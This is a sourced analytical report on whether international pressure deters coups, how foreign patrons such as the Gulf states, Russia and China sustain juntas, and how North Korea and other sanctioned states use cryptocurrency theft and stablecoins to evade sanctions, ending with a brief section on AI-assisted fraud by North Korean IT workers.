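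Singh finds the language of coup leaders more informative than coup counts. During the Cold War, many claimed that soldiers governed better than civilians. Now they usually deny that they have carried out a coup, say they are defending democracy and promise to leave soon. They clearly care how foreigners will react. But they make these speeches after seizing power, so the anti-coup norm may have changed how officers present a coup more than whether they attempt one.

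International pressure may also have made coups less deadly for leaders. Powell, Reynolds and Chacha found that plotters killed the leader in 12 of 67 successful African coups during the Cold War, in 2 of 16 from 1990 to 2001, and in none of 21 from 2002 to 2021. If the risk had stayed at its 1990–2001 level, there would have been about a 6 per cent chance that no leader would be killed in 21 coups. They note that nobody has properly tested whether international pressure explains the decline.

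### What hostile reactions do to a junta

The threat of punishment deters coup plotters more if punishment hurt earlier juntas, so it matters whether foreign hostility shortens a junta's rule. Thyne, Powell and two colleagues have studied how foreign and domestic reactions affect a coup government's survival. Schiel and Powell (2017), in *Silent Guns*, summarise evidence that negative foreign and domestic reactions substantially shorten coup leaders' time in power.

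Their main example also shows why the effects of foreign pressure and domestic opposition are hard to separate. In September 2015 General Gilbert Diendéré and the presidential guard tried to overthrow Burkina Faso's transitional government. The AU imposed travel bans and asset freezes the next day, and ECOWAS drew up terms of surrender. But trade unions, students and political parties had also taken to the streets, and the regular army threatened to retake the capital. After brief fighting the guard returned to barracks. Foreign hostility may have encouraged the army to move, but a coup that nearly everyone in the country opposed would probably have struggled anyway.

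Foreign governments also choose which coups to punish, and they are quicker to do so when they have little to lose, as the American response to Thailand and Egypt showed. Shannon and colleagues (2015) study when and why outsiders respond to coups, and those reasons may themselves affect how long a junta lasts. Condemnation will seem to bring juntas down if outsiders mostly condemn those that already look weak, and will seem to do nothing if they mostly condemn those that are consolidating power.

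Thyne and Hitch (2020) argue in *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups* that coup leaders who receive support from democratic governments have a reason to hold elections, because they want to keep that support, while those who face condemnation become more authoritarian to survive. Their tests found that foreign reactions play a key role in how democratic the new government becomes. This complicates the view, shared by Marinov and Goemans, that coup leaders hold elections because donors threaten to cut off aid.

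The two views are compatible if support depends on what the junta does. Officers have a reason to hold a free election if a donor promises to pay once they have done so, but not if it only condemns them. Thyne and Hitch complain that even democratic governments apply their own rules haphazardly, so a junta has to guess how they will respond. It is also possible that outsiders condemned the worst juntas because they could already see where those juntas were heading.

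### Sanctions can also encourage coups

Langer (2024), in *Western Sanctions and Coups d'État*, examined whether sanctions make coups more likely. A ruler who loses trade and aid has less money to keep officers loyal, but may gain support by blaming foreigners. The data cover 156 countries from 1972 to 2013 and include 183 coup attempts in 5,219 country-years, an average risk of 3.5 per cent per country per year. Langer compared countries with and without American or European sanctions in the previous year, controlling for region, year, income, conflict, regime type and earlier coups.

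After 1991, Western sanctions were associated with an increase of 1.7 percentage points in the yearly risk of a coup attempt and 2.1 points in the risk of a successful coup. These are large increases, equal to about half the average risk or more. In non-democracies, the risk of an attempt rose by 3.6 points. Over the whole period, the effect was 4.2 points at first and shrank by about 0.7 points a year, so it would disappear after roughly six years.

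The result depends heavily on which other factors the model includes. Over the whole period, sanctions were associated with a 2-point rise in the risk of an attempt, but this fell to 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from chance, once Langer controlled for political conditions. Western governments often impose sanctions on repressive and unstable states, which are prone to coups anyway, so the association may not be causal. Langer found no unusual rise in coups in the three years before sanctions, which partly answers this objection. But he compared countries within a region rather than tracking each country against its own past, so lasting differences between those countries could still bias his estimate.

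The sanctions Langer studied had many aims, including human rights and counter-terrorism, and he did not study how the threat of sanctions after a coup affects officers who are considering one. The threat may deter coups against elected presidents, while sanctions already in force may encourage coups against whoever is in office. If so, sanctions on a junta would make it more vulnerable to another coup. That might worry a plotter who hopes to rule for long, but it would not bring back the elected government.

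### Giving officers something to lose

*Institutionalized Defense Cooperation and Regime Security* (Rahman 2026) reports one of the largest effects in recent work. It examines defence cooperation agreements, which are treaties between two states that cover matters such as training, arms purchases and joint exercises but do not oblige either to fight for the other. By 2010 about 140 countries had at least one. In data on 160 countries from 1980 to 2010, the odds of a coup attempt were less than half as high in countries with an agreement as in those without one. Additional agreements, up to about eight or ten, reduced the odds a little more.

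Rahman argues that the agreements bring the army weapons and training that a government cannot easily divert to other uses, and that foreign states may stop the supply if the army overthrows the government. Officers therefore have more to lose from a coup.

Coup-prone states might find it harder to get such agreements, so Rahman also predicted each country's agreements from those its neighbours had signed earlier. In a separate test, he compared coup trends before and after countries signed. Both tests supported his main result. The first is valid only if neighbours' agreements have no other connection with a country's coup risk, which is doubtful in regions where armies were signing agreements and adopting anti-coup rules in the same years.

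The study also can't show whether officers refrained from coups because they feared losing the benefits or because better equipment and foreign courses had made them content. Rahman points out that Egypt's army in 2013, Mali's in 2021 and Niger's in 2023 all lost foreign military support after their coups. The risk of losing support is therefore real, but it did not deter these three armies, which had a lot to lose.

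Signing a pact probably does little by itself to deter coups. Rahman found no consistent benefit from formal alliances. Tamamizu's dissertation on how military pacts affect security at home, *Shielding the State, Shaking the Regime* (2026), found no systematic effect from nonaggression and neutrality pacts.

### The forecasts of 2017

By September 2017 Africa had gone two years without a coup attempt and almost three without a successful coup. Schiel and Powell wrote that the decline seemed to be gaining momentum, but warned that coups would remain possible while so many illegitimate governments survived. A month later Kamissa Camara, later Mali's foreign minister, wrote that "the time for coups is over" (quoted by ACCORD). When Zimbabwe's army moved against Mugabe that November, the Pew Research Center (2017) called this the first such seizure of power anywhere in three years and a reminder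 of how rare coups had become.

The long-term decline was real, but the two quiet years were weak evidence that it would continue. If attempts happened independently at the 2010s average of 1.7 a year, a decade would have roughly a 40 per cent chance of containing a stretch of at least two years without one. The poverty, insurgencies and disputed elections that make coups likely had also persisted.

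### Why coups returned after 2020

Chance is a possible but weak explanation for the increase. If coup attempts had continued at the rate of the 2010s, the probability of 17 or more in six years would have been about 3 per cent. The true probability is somewhat higher, because people chose 2020 as the starting point only after noticing the increase.

Many commentators blame weaker enforcement. António Guterres, then the UN secretary-general, said in 2021 that some military leaders felt they had "total impunity". He attributed this to divisions between the great powers, the pandemic and a weak Security Council. Powell, Reynolds and Chacha compare Chad in 2021 with Togo in 2005, where the army also installed a dead president's son in place of the speaker of parliament. ECOWAS froze the assets of Togo's coup leaders, the AU suspended the country and the United States ended military aid. Chad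 received no comparable punishment.

The timing does not fit well with the idea that lax enforcement encouraged the recent coups. Mali's coup of August 2020 came before the African Union's leniency towards Chad in 2021. The AU had also made earlier exceptions, accepting the election of coup leaders in Mauritania in 2009 and Egypt in 2014 and not suspending Burkina Faso in 2014 or Zimbabwe in 2017. These lapses fell in or just before the 2010s, the decade with the fewest coup attempts since the 1950s. In August 2023, a month after ECOWAS imposed its harshest sanctions on Niger, officers in Gabon seized power. Enforcement could still have mattered if officers were slow to notice the exceptions, or if they cared more about how long penalties lasted than how quickly they came.

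Others think coups are contagious. A commentary from the University of Maryland states that a successful coup significantly raises the risk in neighbouring countries, and allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*, published after the attempt in Benin, argues that would-be coup leaders are learning from others' success. The Foreign Policy Research Institute finds the statistical evidence "consistently underwhelming", but suggests that contagion may be real and hard to detect because presidents take precautions. On the day of Gabon's coup, Rwanda's president retired twelve generals, and within a day Cameroon's president had reshuffled senior defence officials.

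Singh argues that coups cluster because neighbouring countries share the conditions that produce them, not because coups spread from one country to another. The most vulnerable countries are poor, have had coups before, and have governments that are neither established democracies nor well-organised dictatorships. An officer in a rich democracy will not stage a coup because officers in Burkina Faso did. Part of the cluster also comes from the "coup trap", in which one coup makes another more likely in the same country. Mali and Burkina Faso had two coups each.

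Singh's account explains where coups happen better than when. Most of these countries were also poor and badly governed in 2016, when there were no coups. Growing jihadist violence helps explain the timing in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, where officers blamed their governments for losing the war, but not the coups in Guinea, Gabon or Madagascar. UNDP (2026) looks for the causes of the three attempts of 2025 in a combination of long-standing weaknesses, changing politics and immediate triggers, which is probably right but hard to test.

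Imitation is also hard to distinguish from weak enforcement. An officer in Gabon who saw the juntas in Mali and Burkina Faso survive their penalties, and decided that he could too, would have been both copying them and responding to weak deterrence. Insecurity and earlier coups probably explain most of the wave in the Sahel. The survival of those juntas may have encouraged officers elsewhere, though nobody has measured how much.

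### The likely size of the effect

Coup attempts in Africa fell from 39 in the 1990s to 17 in the 2010s. If foreign pressure had caused the whole decline, it would have prevented about 22 attempts, or slightly more than half. This is a generous upper estimate, because growth, elections and the weakening of the coup trap probably also contributed. Rahman also estimates a halving, but that figure concerns the benefits of military cooperation and not the threat of punishment alone. None of these studies can rule out that the threat had no effect.

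International pressure seems most likely to reduce coup attempts by between a tenth and a third, or about 4 to 13 fewer in a decade like the 1990s, though this is a judgement and not a result from any one study. Other forces can easily outweigh an effect of that size. Attempts rose from 1.7 to 2.8 a year after 2020 even though the AU suspended almost every country where a coup succeeded. The effect would also be hard to detect, because chance alone typically moves a decade's total of 39 up or down by about six. Even a deterrent that prevented one attempt in five would barely show in the yearly counts.

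## Foreign backers of coup governments

Many recent juntas have outlasted their suspensions partly because other states supported them. A patron can replace lost money, arms or markets, protect the ruler from his own soldiers, or block action in international bodies. In the earlier calculation, a patron who halved the damage from punishment made the coup worth attempting again. Few patrons supply everything a junta needs, so most juntas have relied on several.

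### Gulf money for Egypt

Within about a week of Morsi's overthrow in July 2013, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates promised Egypt $12 billion. All three feared Morsi's movement, the Muslim Brotherhood. The package was made up of about $3 billion in cash grants, $3 billion in oil products and $6 billion in deposits at Egypt's central bank, which Egypt would eventually have to repay. It equalled eight years of American aid, and the cash grants alone equalled two years.

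When Western governments talked of cutting aid that August, the Saudi foreign minister said that Arab states would make up the difference. By March 2015, Egypt's investment minister put total Gulf aid at $23 billion. The United States had withheld $260 million in cash, in addition to weapons. Even a full American cutoff would have been small compared with the Gulf's aid.

Gulf money could not replace American weapons as easily, because Egypt's air force flew F-16s that needed American parts. Egypt began to look for other suppliers, and in February 2015 it ordered 24 jets from France, a month before Washington released the jets it had withheld.

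### Russian guards in the Sahel

Mali's junta needed fighters more than money. From December 2021 it hired about 1,000 men from Wagner, a Russian mercenary company with close ties to the Kremlin. Mali's government said the men were only instructors. Reuters had reported a price of about $10.8 million a month for the force. Wagner's founder, Yevgeny Prigozhin, led a mutiny in Russia in June 2023 and died in a plane crash two months later. The Russian Defence Ministry then set up its own force, Africa Corps, which took over from Wagner in Mali in June 2025.

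| State | Coup that brought the present ruler to power | First substantial Russian deployment | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | May 2021, after an earlier coup in August 2020 | December 2021 | About 1,000 at first |
| Burkina Faso | September 2022 | January 2024 | About 100 at first |
| Niger | July 2023 | April 2024 | About 100 at first, 200–300 by August 2026 |

There were never enough Russians in the three countries to replace the French and UN forces that left. Estimates of their combined number range from 1,700 to 2,000, according to ABC News' *Russia cements its role as Africa junta protector* (2026). France had about 5,000 soldiers in the region at the height of its operation, and the UN had some 13,000 peacekeepers in Mali alone until the junta told them to leave in 2023.

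Russian forces have a poor military record in Mali. They helped the army retake the northern town of Kidal from Tuareg separatists in November 2023, but lost dozens of men in an ambush near the Algerian border in July 2024. In late April 2026 the separatists and jihadists linked to al-Qaeda attacked across the country, killed the defence minister and drove the army out of Kidal again. allAfrica's *Malian Army Retakes Strategic City of Kidal After Tuareg Separatists Withdraw* (2026) reports that about 120 vehicles carrying Malian and Russian troops entered the town unopposed on 6 October, after air strikes had led the separatists to leave. Almost no civilians still lived there. The month before, jihadists had killed at least 100 soldiers at one army camp. Analysts cited in allAfrica's *Mali Army Retakes Kidal With Russian Support* (2026) doubted that the recapture would be decisive.

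Human rights groups also accuse the Russians and the Malian army of abuses against civilians. UN investigators concluded that Malian troops and foreign fighters killed at least 500 people in the village of Moura in March 2022. Such killings may well have helped the jihadists recruit.

Wassim Nasr of the Soufan Center, an American research organisation, told ABC News that Africa Corps' first priority is to keep the regimes in power, with fighting jihadists second. He thinks it is succeeding in keeping the regimes in power.

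### The Niger mutiny of August 2026

The clearest evidence for Nasr's view comes from Niamey. Around midnight on 28 August 2026, soldiers took some of their colleagues hostage at Base 101, the air base at the capital's main airport, and others fired near the presidential palace 12 kilometres away. Many of the mutineers had been fighting jihadists in the south and west. They seem to have rebelled because so many soldiers were dying. About a week earlier, an attack in the southern Dosso region had reportedly killed at least 18 soldiers.

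The mutineers outnumbered the presidential guards sent against them and held the base for hours. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger’s ruling junta* (2026) cites several analysts who said Africa Corps then intervened on the ground and from the air. By late Saturday loyal forces had killed or arrested dozens of mutineers, and state television showed the prisoners.

Russia's ambassador said that Niger had asked for help, and he gave Africa Corps much of the credit. He had an obvious reason to credit the Russians, but Alwihda Info's *Niger : le commandement militaire remercie le Corps africain russe* (2026) reports that Niger's military command also thanked them. Some analysts thought the outcome of the fighting was uncertain until the Russians joined in. Africa Corps was also partly defending itself, since its headquarters in Niger are at Base 101.

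A force of 200 to 300 is too small to secure a country twice the size of France, but it can change the outcome of a fight over an air base. Protecting a ruler therefore takes far fewer troops than winning his war. Nigeria's intervention in Benin nine months earlier had worked in a similar way, but it protected an elected president, whereas the Russians in Niamey protect a junta, including from officers who might want to restore civilian rule.

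But it doesn't remove the reason for the mutiny. Jihadists had already attacked the same airport in January and June. If Tiani keeps more of his best troops and his Russian allies in Niamey, soldiers in the countryside will be more exposed and have more reason to rebel.

### China's non-interference policy

China has presented non-interference in other countries' internal affairs as a principle of its foreign policy since the 1950s. In practice it deals with whoever controls the state, much as Estrada recommended. A junta can trade with China or borrow from it without promising elections, but the policy doesn't commit China to protecting any particular general.

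After Myanmar's coup in February 2021, Chinese state media described the generals' new appointments as a major cabinet reshuffle. China blocked a Security Council statement condemning the takeover, but two days later accepted a milder one that expressed concern and called for the release of detainees. The UN's special rapporteur on Myanmar, Tom Andrews, later found that at least $1 billion in weapons and related goods had reached the army in the two years after the coup. About $406 million came from Russia and $267 million from China. Another $254 million came from companies in Singapore, even though its government had criticised the coup.

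China's policy in Myanmar has followed its own interests more closely than the principle of non-interference. China has oil and gas pipelines across the country and wanted to shut down the online fraud compounds on its border. When rebel groups attacked the army in the north in October 2023 and promised to close the compounds, China did little to stop them at first. After the rebels captured the city of Lashio the following summer, China closed border crossings and pressed them to return the city to the army, which they did in April 2025. This pressure helped the generals a great deal.

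In the Sahel, China has mattered mainly as a buyer and lender. In April 2024 the state-owned China National Petroleum Corporation advanced Niger's junta $400 million, to be repaid in oil within a year at 7 per cent interest. That was nearly four-fifths of what Niger had owed regional bondholders in missed payments two months earlier. The junta used the resource privilege to get credit when ordinary lenders were wary. ECOWAS had already lifted its sanctions, so the loan did not break them, but it helped Niger recover from them. The company had little control over the relationship, since Niger expelled three Chinese oil executives in March 2025 in a dispute over local staff's pay.

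Russia and China can also protect juntas with their vetoes on the Security Council. In January 2022 they blocked a statement supporting the ECOWAS sanctions on Mali. In August 2023 Russia vetoed the renewal of UN sanctions there, which also ended the work of a panel of experts that had reported on abuses by the army and its foreign partners. Joseph Sany of the United States Institute of Peace told The Washington Times (2022) that coup plotters know the two countries will work together to stop UN sanctions. Sany is probably right, but the vetoes protect juntas less than it seems, because ECOWAS, the EU and the United States can impose sanctions without the Security Council's permission. Mali remained under embargo for nearly six months after the statement failed.

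### Fiji and the case for authoritarian sponsors

Tansey argues that authoritarian sponsors are weakening the anti-coup norm, because coup leaders who can turn to them no longer have to satisfy democratic governments. Fiji is an early example. After Commodore Frank Bainimarama seized power in December 2006, Australia and New Zealand imposed travel bans and cut military ties, and the EU withheld aid for Fiji's sugar industry. Bainimarama responded by seeking closer relations with Asia, above all China. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that China's aid pledges to Fiji rose from about $1 million in 2005 to more than $160 million in 2007.

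In 2009 the Pacific Islands Forum and then the Commonwealth suspended Fiji for failing to hold an election. Bainimarama ruled for nearly eight years without an election before holding one in September 2014. He won and got most of the sanctions lifted.

The Chinese pledges probably made this easier, but China was slow to spend the money. Australia and New Zealand never imposed a trade embargo or stopped their tourists from visiting, and tourism was one of Fiji's largest sources of foreign income. The UN kept hiring Fijian soldiers as peacekeepers despite the two countries' objections. Bainimarama might therefore have lasted almost as long without China. Tansey's argument fits Egypt better, where the sponsors' money arrived immediately and far exceeded the aid at risk.

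### Whether China and Russia undermine Western sanctions

*Do China and Russia Undermine US Sanctions?* (Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2022) uses trade data to test whether China and Russia routinely rescue countries under Western sanctions. It covers 184 countries from 1995 to 2019, 78 of which the United States sanctioned at some point without a UN mandate. The study compares changes in trade between countries under sanctions and those not under sanctions, accounting for income, conflict, democracy and human rights. Trade was not already falling in the three years before sanctions began, which makes it more likely that the sanctions caused the later changes.

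Russia's trade with the sanctioned countries did not change, while China's fell by more than American trade did. Sanctions tend to weaken a country's industry and currency, so it can afford fewer goods from anyone, and foreign firms may fear that the United States will punish them too.

*Do China and Russia undermine Western sanctions?* (Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier 2024), the published version, covers American and EU sanctions from 2002 to 2019. It again finds no systematic sanction-busting by Russia and no robust rise in China's total trade. But China's trade in raw materials and in "critical goods", which include arms and explosives, increased notably. The result for China seems to depend on the period and the sanctions studied.

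The studies are good evidence that a sanctioned government cannot count on Russia or China to replace its lost trade. They are much weaker evidence about juntas, because most of the sanctions had nothing to do with coups and the data end before Wagner reached Mali. Trade statistics also leave out loans, mercenaries, vetoes and smuggled gold. Juntas especially want to trade raw materials and weapons, so China's small role in total trade could still matter to them.

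### Whether patrons cause coups

The evidence that foreign states help officers take power differs greatly in quality from the evidence that they help them keep it. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies, an institute within the US Defense Department, accuses Russia of "actively supporting coups in Africa". It reports that Russia urged Sudan's army to seize power, and that pro-Russian disinformation in Mali fed the protests that officers used to justify the 2020 coup. It also says that several members of Mali's junta had studied in Russia, and that Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE emboldened Saied in Tunisia.

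Some of this is plausible, but it doesn't show that any of these coups would not have happened without foreign help. Malians had good reasons of their own to protest, including a disputed election and a worsening war. Training abroad is also weak evidence, since American programmes have trained coup leaders. PRI (2022) reports that a 2017 study linked two such programmes to a doubling of coup risk, while later research by McLaughlin and colleagues on a much wider range of programmes reached a different conclusion.

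The dates also suggest that Russian support in the Sahel came after the coups. Russian forces arrived in Mali 16 months after the first coup, in Burkina Faso 16 months after Traoré's and in Niger nine months after Tiani's. The American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, who would have had little reason to protect Moscow, said in August 2023 that Russia had not instigated the coup in Niger but was trying to exploit it.

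Evidence of foreign backing before a coup is better for the Cold War, because governments have since opened some of their archives. Bennett, in *International conspiracies*, uses declassified American records to argue that how much foreign governments can achieve depends on the existing risk of a coup in the target state. On this view, a foreign sponsor is of little use to plotters in a stable country. Researchers have much less evidence on recent coups. The Cline Center's dataset records whether foreign governments were involved in a coup, but not which ones.

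Foreign patrons could also encourage coups without taking part, if officers expect to find a backer after seizing power. USIP, Sany's institute, says that coup leaders increasingly evade pressure by exploiting competition between major powers. Burkina Faso's second coup in 2022 is the most suggestive case. A member of the junta said that its leader, Paul-Henri Damiba, had resisted calls from Traoré and others to work with new partners, especially Russia, and some of Traoré's supporters waved Russian flags in the streets. Traoré therefore likely expected Russian help, but this evidence does not make it likely that he would have abandoned the coup without it.

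Western states have also backed coup governments, as the United States did in Iran in 1953. In 2021 France endorsed the military takeover in its ally Chad, citing "exceptional circumstances". The Institute for Security Studies' *Are foreign actors scapegoated in Africa's coups?* contrasts this with France and the United States' suspension of aid to Guinea, Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger. Chad nevertheless ended its defence agreement with France in November 2024, and the last French troops left two months later.

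### The price of a patron

Sudan's generals have negotiated for years over a Russian naval base on the Red Sea. In Mali, Wagner seems to have earned most of its income from fees, but a Russian company has a minority stake in a gold refinery that the government began building near Bamako in 2025. In Egypt, el-Sisi agreed in April 2016 to hand two Red Sea islands to Saudi Arabia, one of his backers, and the decision provoked rare street protests. That October the Saudi state oil company suspended oil deliveries to Egypt for several months, around the time that Egypt voted for a Russian resolution on Syria that the Saudis opposed.

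The Sahel juntas have tried not to depend entirely on Russia, buying Turkish drones and keeping their Chinese mining and oil investors. But they would struggle to replace Africa Corps quickly because they have broken with France and the United States. Beverly Ochieng, an analyst at the consultancy Control Risks, told ABC News that the security arrangements depend heavily on the three countries' current leaders. Russia therefore has a reason to defend those men, and a general who replaced one of them might have to renegotiate the arrangements.

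Russia has few resources to spare because it is fighting in Ukraine and is under sanctions. In August 2024, a Russian unit withdrew about 100 men from Burkina Faso to help defend Russia's Kursk region against a Ukrainian attack. That December, Russia gave Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, refuge but did not save his government, which it had fought to defend for nine years. The rulers of Mali and Niger almost certainly noticed these events.

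Russia also cannot finance these states as the Gulf monarchies financed Egypt. It has sent some free grain, but the juntas still borrow on the West African regional market and from international lenders. In September 2023, a year after Traoré's coup, the IMF approved a programme of about $300 million for Burkina Faso. The United States and European countries have enough votes in the IMF to make such loans much harder to get, so they kept some leverage over a government that had chosen Russia as its protector.

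## Cryptocurrency and cyber theft under sanctions

A government cut off from foreign banks, with no patron rich enough to make up the loss, can still use cryptocurrency, which consists of digital tokens that people can send abroad without a bank. It can earn these tokens by selling goods, or steal them. North Korea has stolen far more than any other state. Its rulers did not come to power in a coup, but they have been under severe UN sanctions for nearly a decade, so their record shows roughly how much an isolated government can raise this way.

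### What North Korea steals

Estimates of North Korean theft come mainly from companies that trace cryptocurrency, such as Chainalysis and TRM Labs, and from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven governments. *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), an MSMT report, counts only thefts that the group's members can confidently attribute to North Korea, so its figures are lower than the companies'.

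| Year | Cryptocurrency stolen by North Korea | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About $1.7 billion | Chainalysis |
| 2023 | $0.7–0.8 billion | Chainalysis; implied by MSMT |
| 2024 | $1.2–1.3 billion | MSMT; Chainalysis |
| 2025 | $2.0 billion | Chainalysis |
| 2026, to 30 October | $7.4 billion | TRM Labs |

A few very large thefts make up most of these totals. In February 2025 North Korean hackers took nearly $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai. This was about 40 per cent of all the cryptocurrency stolen worldwide that year, according to Fortune (2025), and more than 70 per cent of North Korea's total. Around 29 October 2026 the same group took $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange. TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* attributes 100 thefts since 2017 to the country, five of which brought in $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion.

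North Korea would have had a poor year for cyber theft in 2026 without Binance. It stole $643 million in the first half, according to TRM Labs figures carried by the Thai news site RYT9. *North Korean cybercriminals linked to $352M heist from crypto exchange Bitget* (Reddy, 2026) describes the largest theft of the following months. Together these come to about $1 billion, half the 2025 total, and a government can hardly plan a budget around income this irregular.

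North Korea has a steadier income from programmers who take remote jobs with foreign companies under false identities. The UN's experts estimated in 2024 that these IT workers earned $250–600 million a year. MSMT found 1,000 to 1,500 of them in China, and says IT workers there and in Russia may earn up to $10,000 a month. At that rate, the workers in China would earn at most $180 million a year, so the UN estimate must assume many more workers elsewhere, including inside North Korea.

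MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) puts the government's income from all its workers abroad at $450–800 million in 2025. The state takes 80 to 90 per cent of their wages. Some IT workers live abroad, so adding the two estimates may count some income twice.

### What the money can pay for

North Korea imported goods worth $2.66 billion in 2025 and exported $469 million, according to South Korean trade figures in Nasz Dziennik's *W 2025 r. handel zagraniczny Korei Płn. wzrósł o 16 proc* (2026). By these figures, that year's thefts would have covered nine-tenths of the trade deficit. But the figures evidently leave out most dealings with Russia, since China accounts for 98 per cent of the recorded trade.

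MSMT calculates that theft supplied about a third of North Korea's foreign currency in 2024, which implies a total of roughly $3.6 billion. Bloomberg Economics, cited by 24 Канал (2026), estimates that military cooperation with Russia alone earned the country $22 billion between 2022 and 2025, an average of $5.5 billion a year. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless Russia paid largely in goods or paid much more in other years than in 2024.

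Weapons spending is even harder to estimate, because North Korea has published no budget figures in absolute terms since the early 1980s. A South Korean defence institute estimated that the 33 missiles launched in the first half of 2022 cost $400–650 million. The 2025 thefts would have paid for that three to five times over. But much of the cost is labour and materials that the government can buy with its own currency, so the stolen money probably matters most for imported parts.

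Theft cannot sustain North Korea's whole economy. Lee Yeon-woo (2026), in *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say*, reports that the Binance theft equals 22 per cent of the country's 2025 output, which implies output of about $29 billion. Thefts in earlier years came to well under a tenth of that. The economy grew by 3.5 per cent in 2025, but *Arms Sales to Russia and Trade With China* (2026), an analysis from the Korea Economic Institute of America, attributes the growth mainly to those two sources. Since May 2024, the North Korean currency has lost about three-quarters of its value against the dollar, and the price of rice has risen to more than five times its earlier level. Little of the stolen money seems to reach ordinary households.

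### From stolen coins to goods

Most sellers of machinery, fuel or metal want ordinary money, so North Korea needs exchanges, banks and brokers abroad to convert what it steals. MSMT found that North Korea relied heavily on brokers in China and had used at least fifteen Chinese banks. The government receives less than the published totals, because these value the coins at the moment of theft and the middlemen keep a share. Some sellers accept stablecoins, tokens that an issuer promises to redeem at a fixed price, usually one dollar. North Korean officials have used them in deals for military equipment and copper.

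An isolated state that steals cryptocurrency still depends on foreigners, in this case mainly people within reach of the Chinese police. Several MSMT members gave China names and details in 2024. If China had acted on all of this information, theft would probably have become much less profitable.

Other governments and companies have become better at freezing stolen coins. Two months after the Bybit theft, the exchange's chief executive said that only 3.8 per cent of the money had been frozen. By September 2025, MSMT reported, the thieves had converted the proceeds into ordinary currency. After the Binance theft, TRM Labs counted nearly $2.7 billion, or 42 per cent, frozen within about a day. Most of that was in stablecoins, which their issuers can freeze wherever they are held. But the thieves also held $2.4 billion in assets that have no issuer to freeze them.

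Freezing money is also only the first step towards returning it. AP's *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) explains that the government usually files a claim and a judge then decides who owns the funds. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) announced such a claim on 23 November for $1.1 billion and put the total frozen, seized or returned so far at more than $2.9 billion.

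Even if Binance recovers all of that, the thieves will have kept about $3.4 billion, more than North Korea's recorded imports for 2025. Adam Farrar of Bloomberg Economics told Lee Yeon-woo that such sums, together with closer ties to Russia and China, give Kim Jong Un less reason to compromise over nuclear weapons.

### Who monitors the sanctions

A UN panel of experts investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea until April 2024, when its mandate expired because Russia had vetoed the renewal. China abstained. That October, eleven countries formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the work: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

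MSMT can publish its members' intelligence without Russia's or China's agreement. It names Chinese banks and brokers, and it warned 35 countries before publishing its findings on North Korean workers. But it has no UN mandate, and all its members are on one side of the dispute. North Korea calls it illegal and dismisses its findings on cyber theft as fabricated, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Briefs U.N. on DPRK Sanctions Evasion*. The old panel included Russian and Chinese experts, which made its conclusions harder to reject.

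The sanctions remain in force, and governments keep adding to them. On 28 October 2026 the United States sanctioned ten North Koreans and Russians over fraud by IT workers, as Sokolin (2026) reported in *US sanctions 10 North Korean and Russian nationals*. The Binance theft came about a day later.

### Iran, Russia and Venezuela

Other sanctioned governments use cryptocurrency mainly to get paid for exports and pay for imports. ThaiCERT's *Cybercrime Involving Cryptocurrency Reaches Record High in 2025* says that the volume of transactions by sanctioned people and organisations rose by 694 per cent in 2025.

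Much of the increase came from Russia. A token called A7A5, tied to the rouble, handled more than $93 billion in less than a year, according to Chainalysis. This total counts a coin each time it changes hands, so the goods it paid for were worth much less. The United States had sanctioned the Moscow exchange Garantex in 2022, but it kept operating. In March 2025 American, German and Finnish authorities seized its servers, and Tether, the company behind the largest stablecoin, froze about $28 million. Customers then moved to a successor, Grinex, which the United States sanctioned that August. The EU banned dealings in A7A5 that autumn.

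Chainalysis puts activity in Iran's cryptocurrency market at about $7.8 billion in 2025. Elliptic, a British tracing company, found that Iran's central bank had bought at least $507 million of Tether's stablecoin. In September 2025 Israel ordered the seizure of 187 accounts that it linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. By Elliptic's count, the accounts had received $1.5 billion, but only about $1.5 million remained. Freezes work mainly on stored money, since they do little about money that has already been spent.

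Venezuela launched a state cryptocurrency, the petro, in 2018. President Trump barred Americans from using it within weeks, few others wanted it, and the government closed it in January 2024. The state oil company had more success with Tether's stablecoin, but it had to sell through little-known middlemen and, without access to foreign banks or courts, had few ways to make them pay. By March 2023 its customers owed it about $21 billion, according to company documents seen by Reuters. The police had also arrested the head of the government's cryptocurrency agency by then.

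Stablecoin issuance is close to being a chokepoint, a service with so few suppliers that they can cut off everyone who needs it. Since December 2023 Tether has frozen accounts that appear on the American sanctions list. The stablecoin A7A5, which no Western company issues, is partly an attempt to avoid such freezes, but its holders still have to find someone outside Russia who will accept it.

### What AI changes

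The best evidence that AI helps North Korea concerns its IT workers. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that some of them were using its Claude models to win and keep jobs at large American companies. They appeared unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without this help. If so, AI had already reduced the need for years of training.

Fraud seems to have become more lucrative too. Chainalysis found in January 2026 that scams with financial links to sellers of AI tools took in an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for other scams. Larger gangs may be more likely to buy AI tools, so AI probably caused only part of the difference. AP reports that the FBI also blamed North Korea for a scheme that took $400 million in 18 months and involved deepfakes, which are convincing fake videos made with AI.

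The evidence that hackers used AI is thinner for the largest thefts. The average loss per suspected North Korean attack rose from $51 million in 2021 to $186 million in 2026, according to Lee Yeon-woo, but the Binance theft alone could account for most of that increase. TRM Labs wrote in April 2026 that its analysts had "begun to speculate" that the hackers were using AI. North Korea also stole more than $600 million from the Ronin network in March 2022, before today's AI tools existed.

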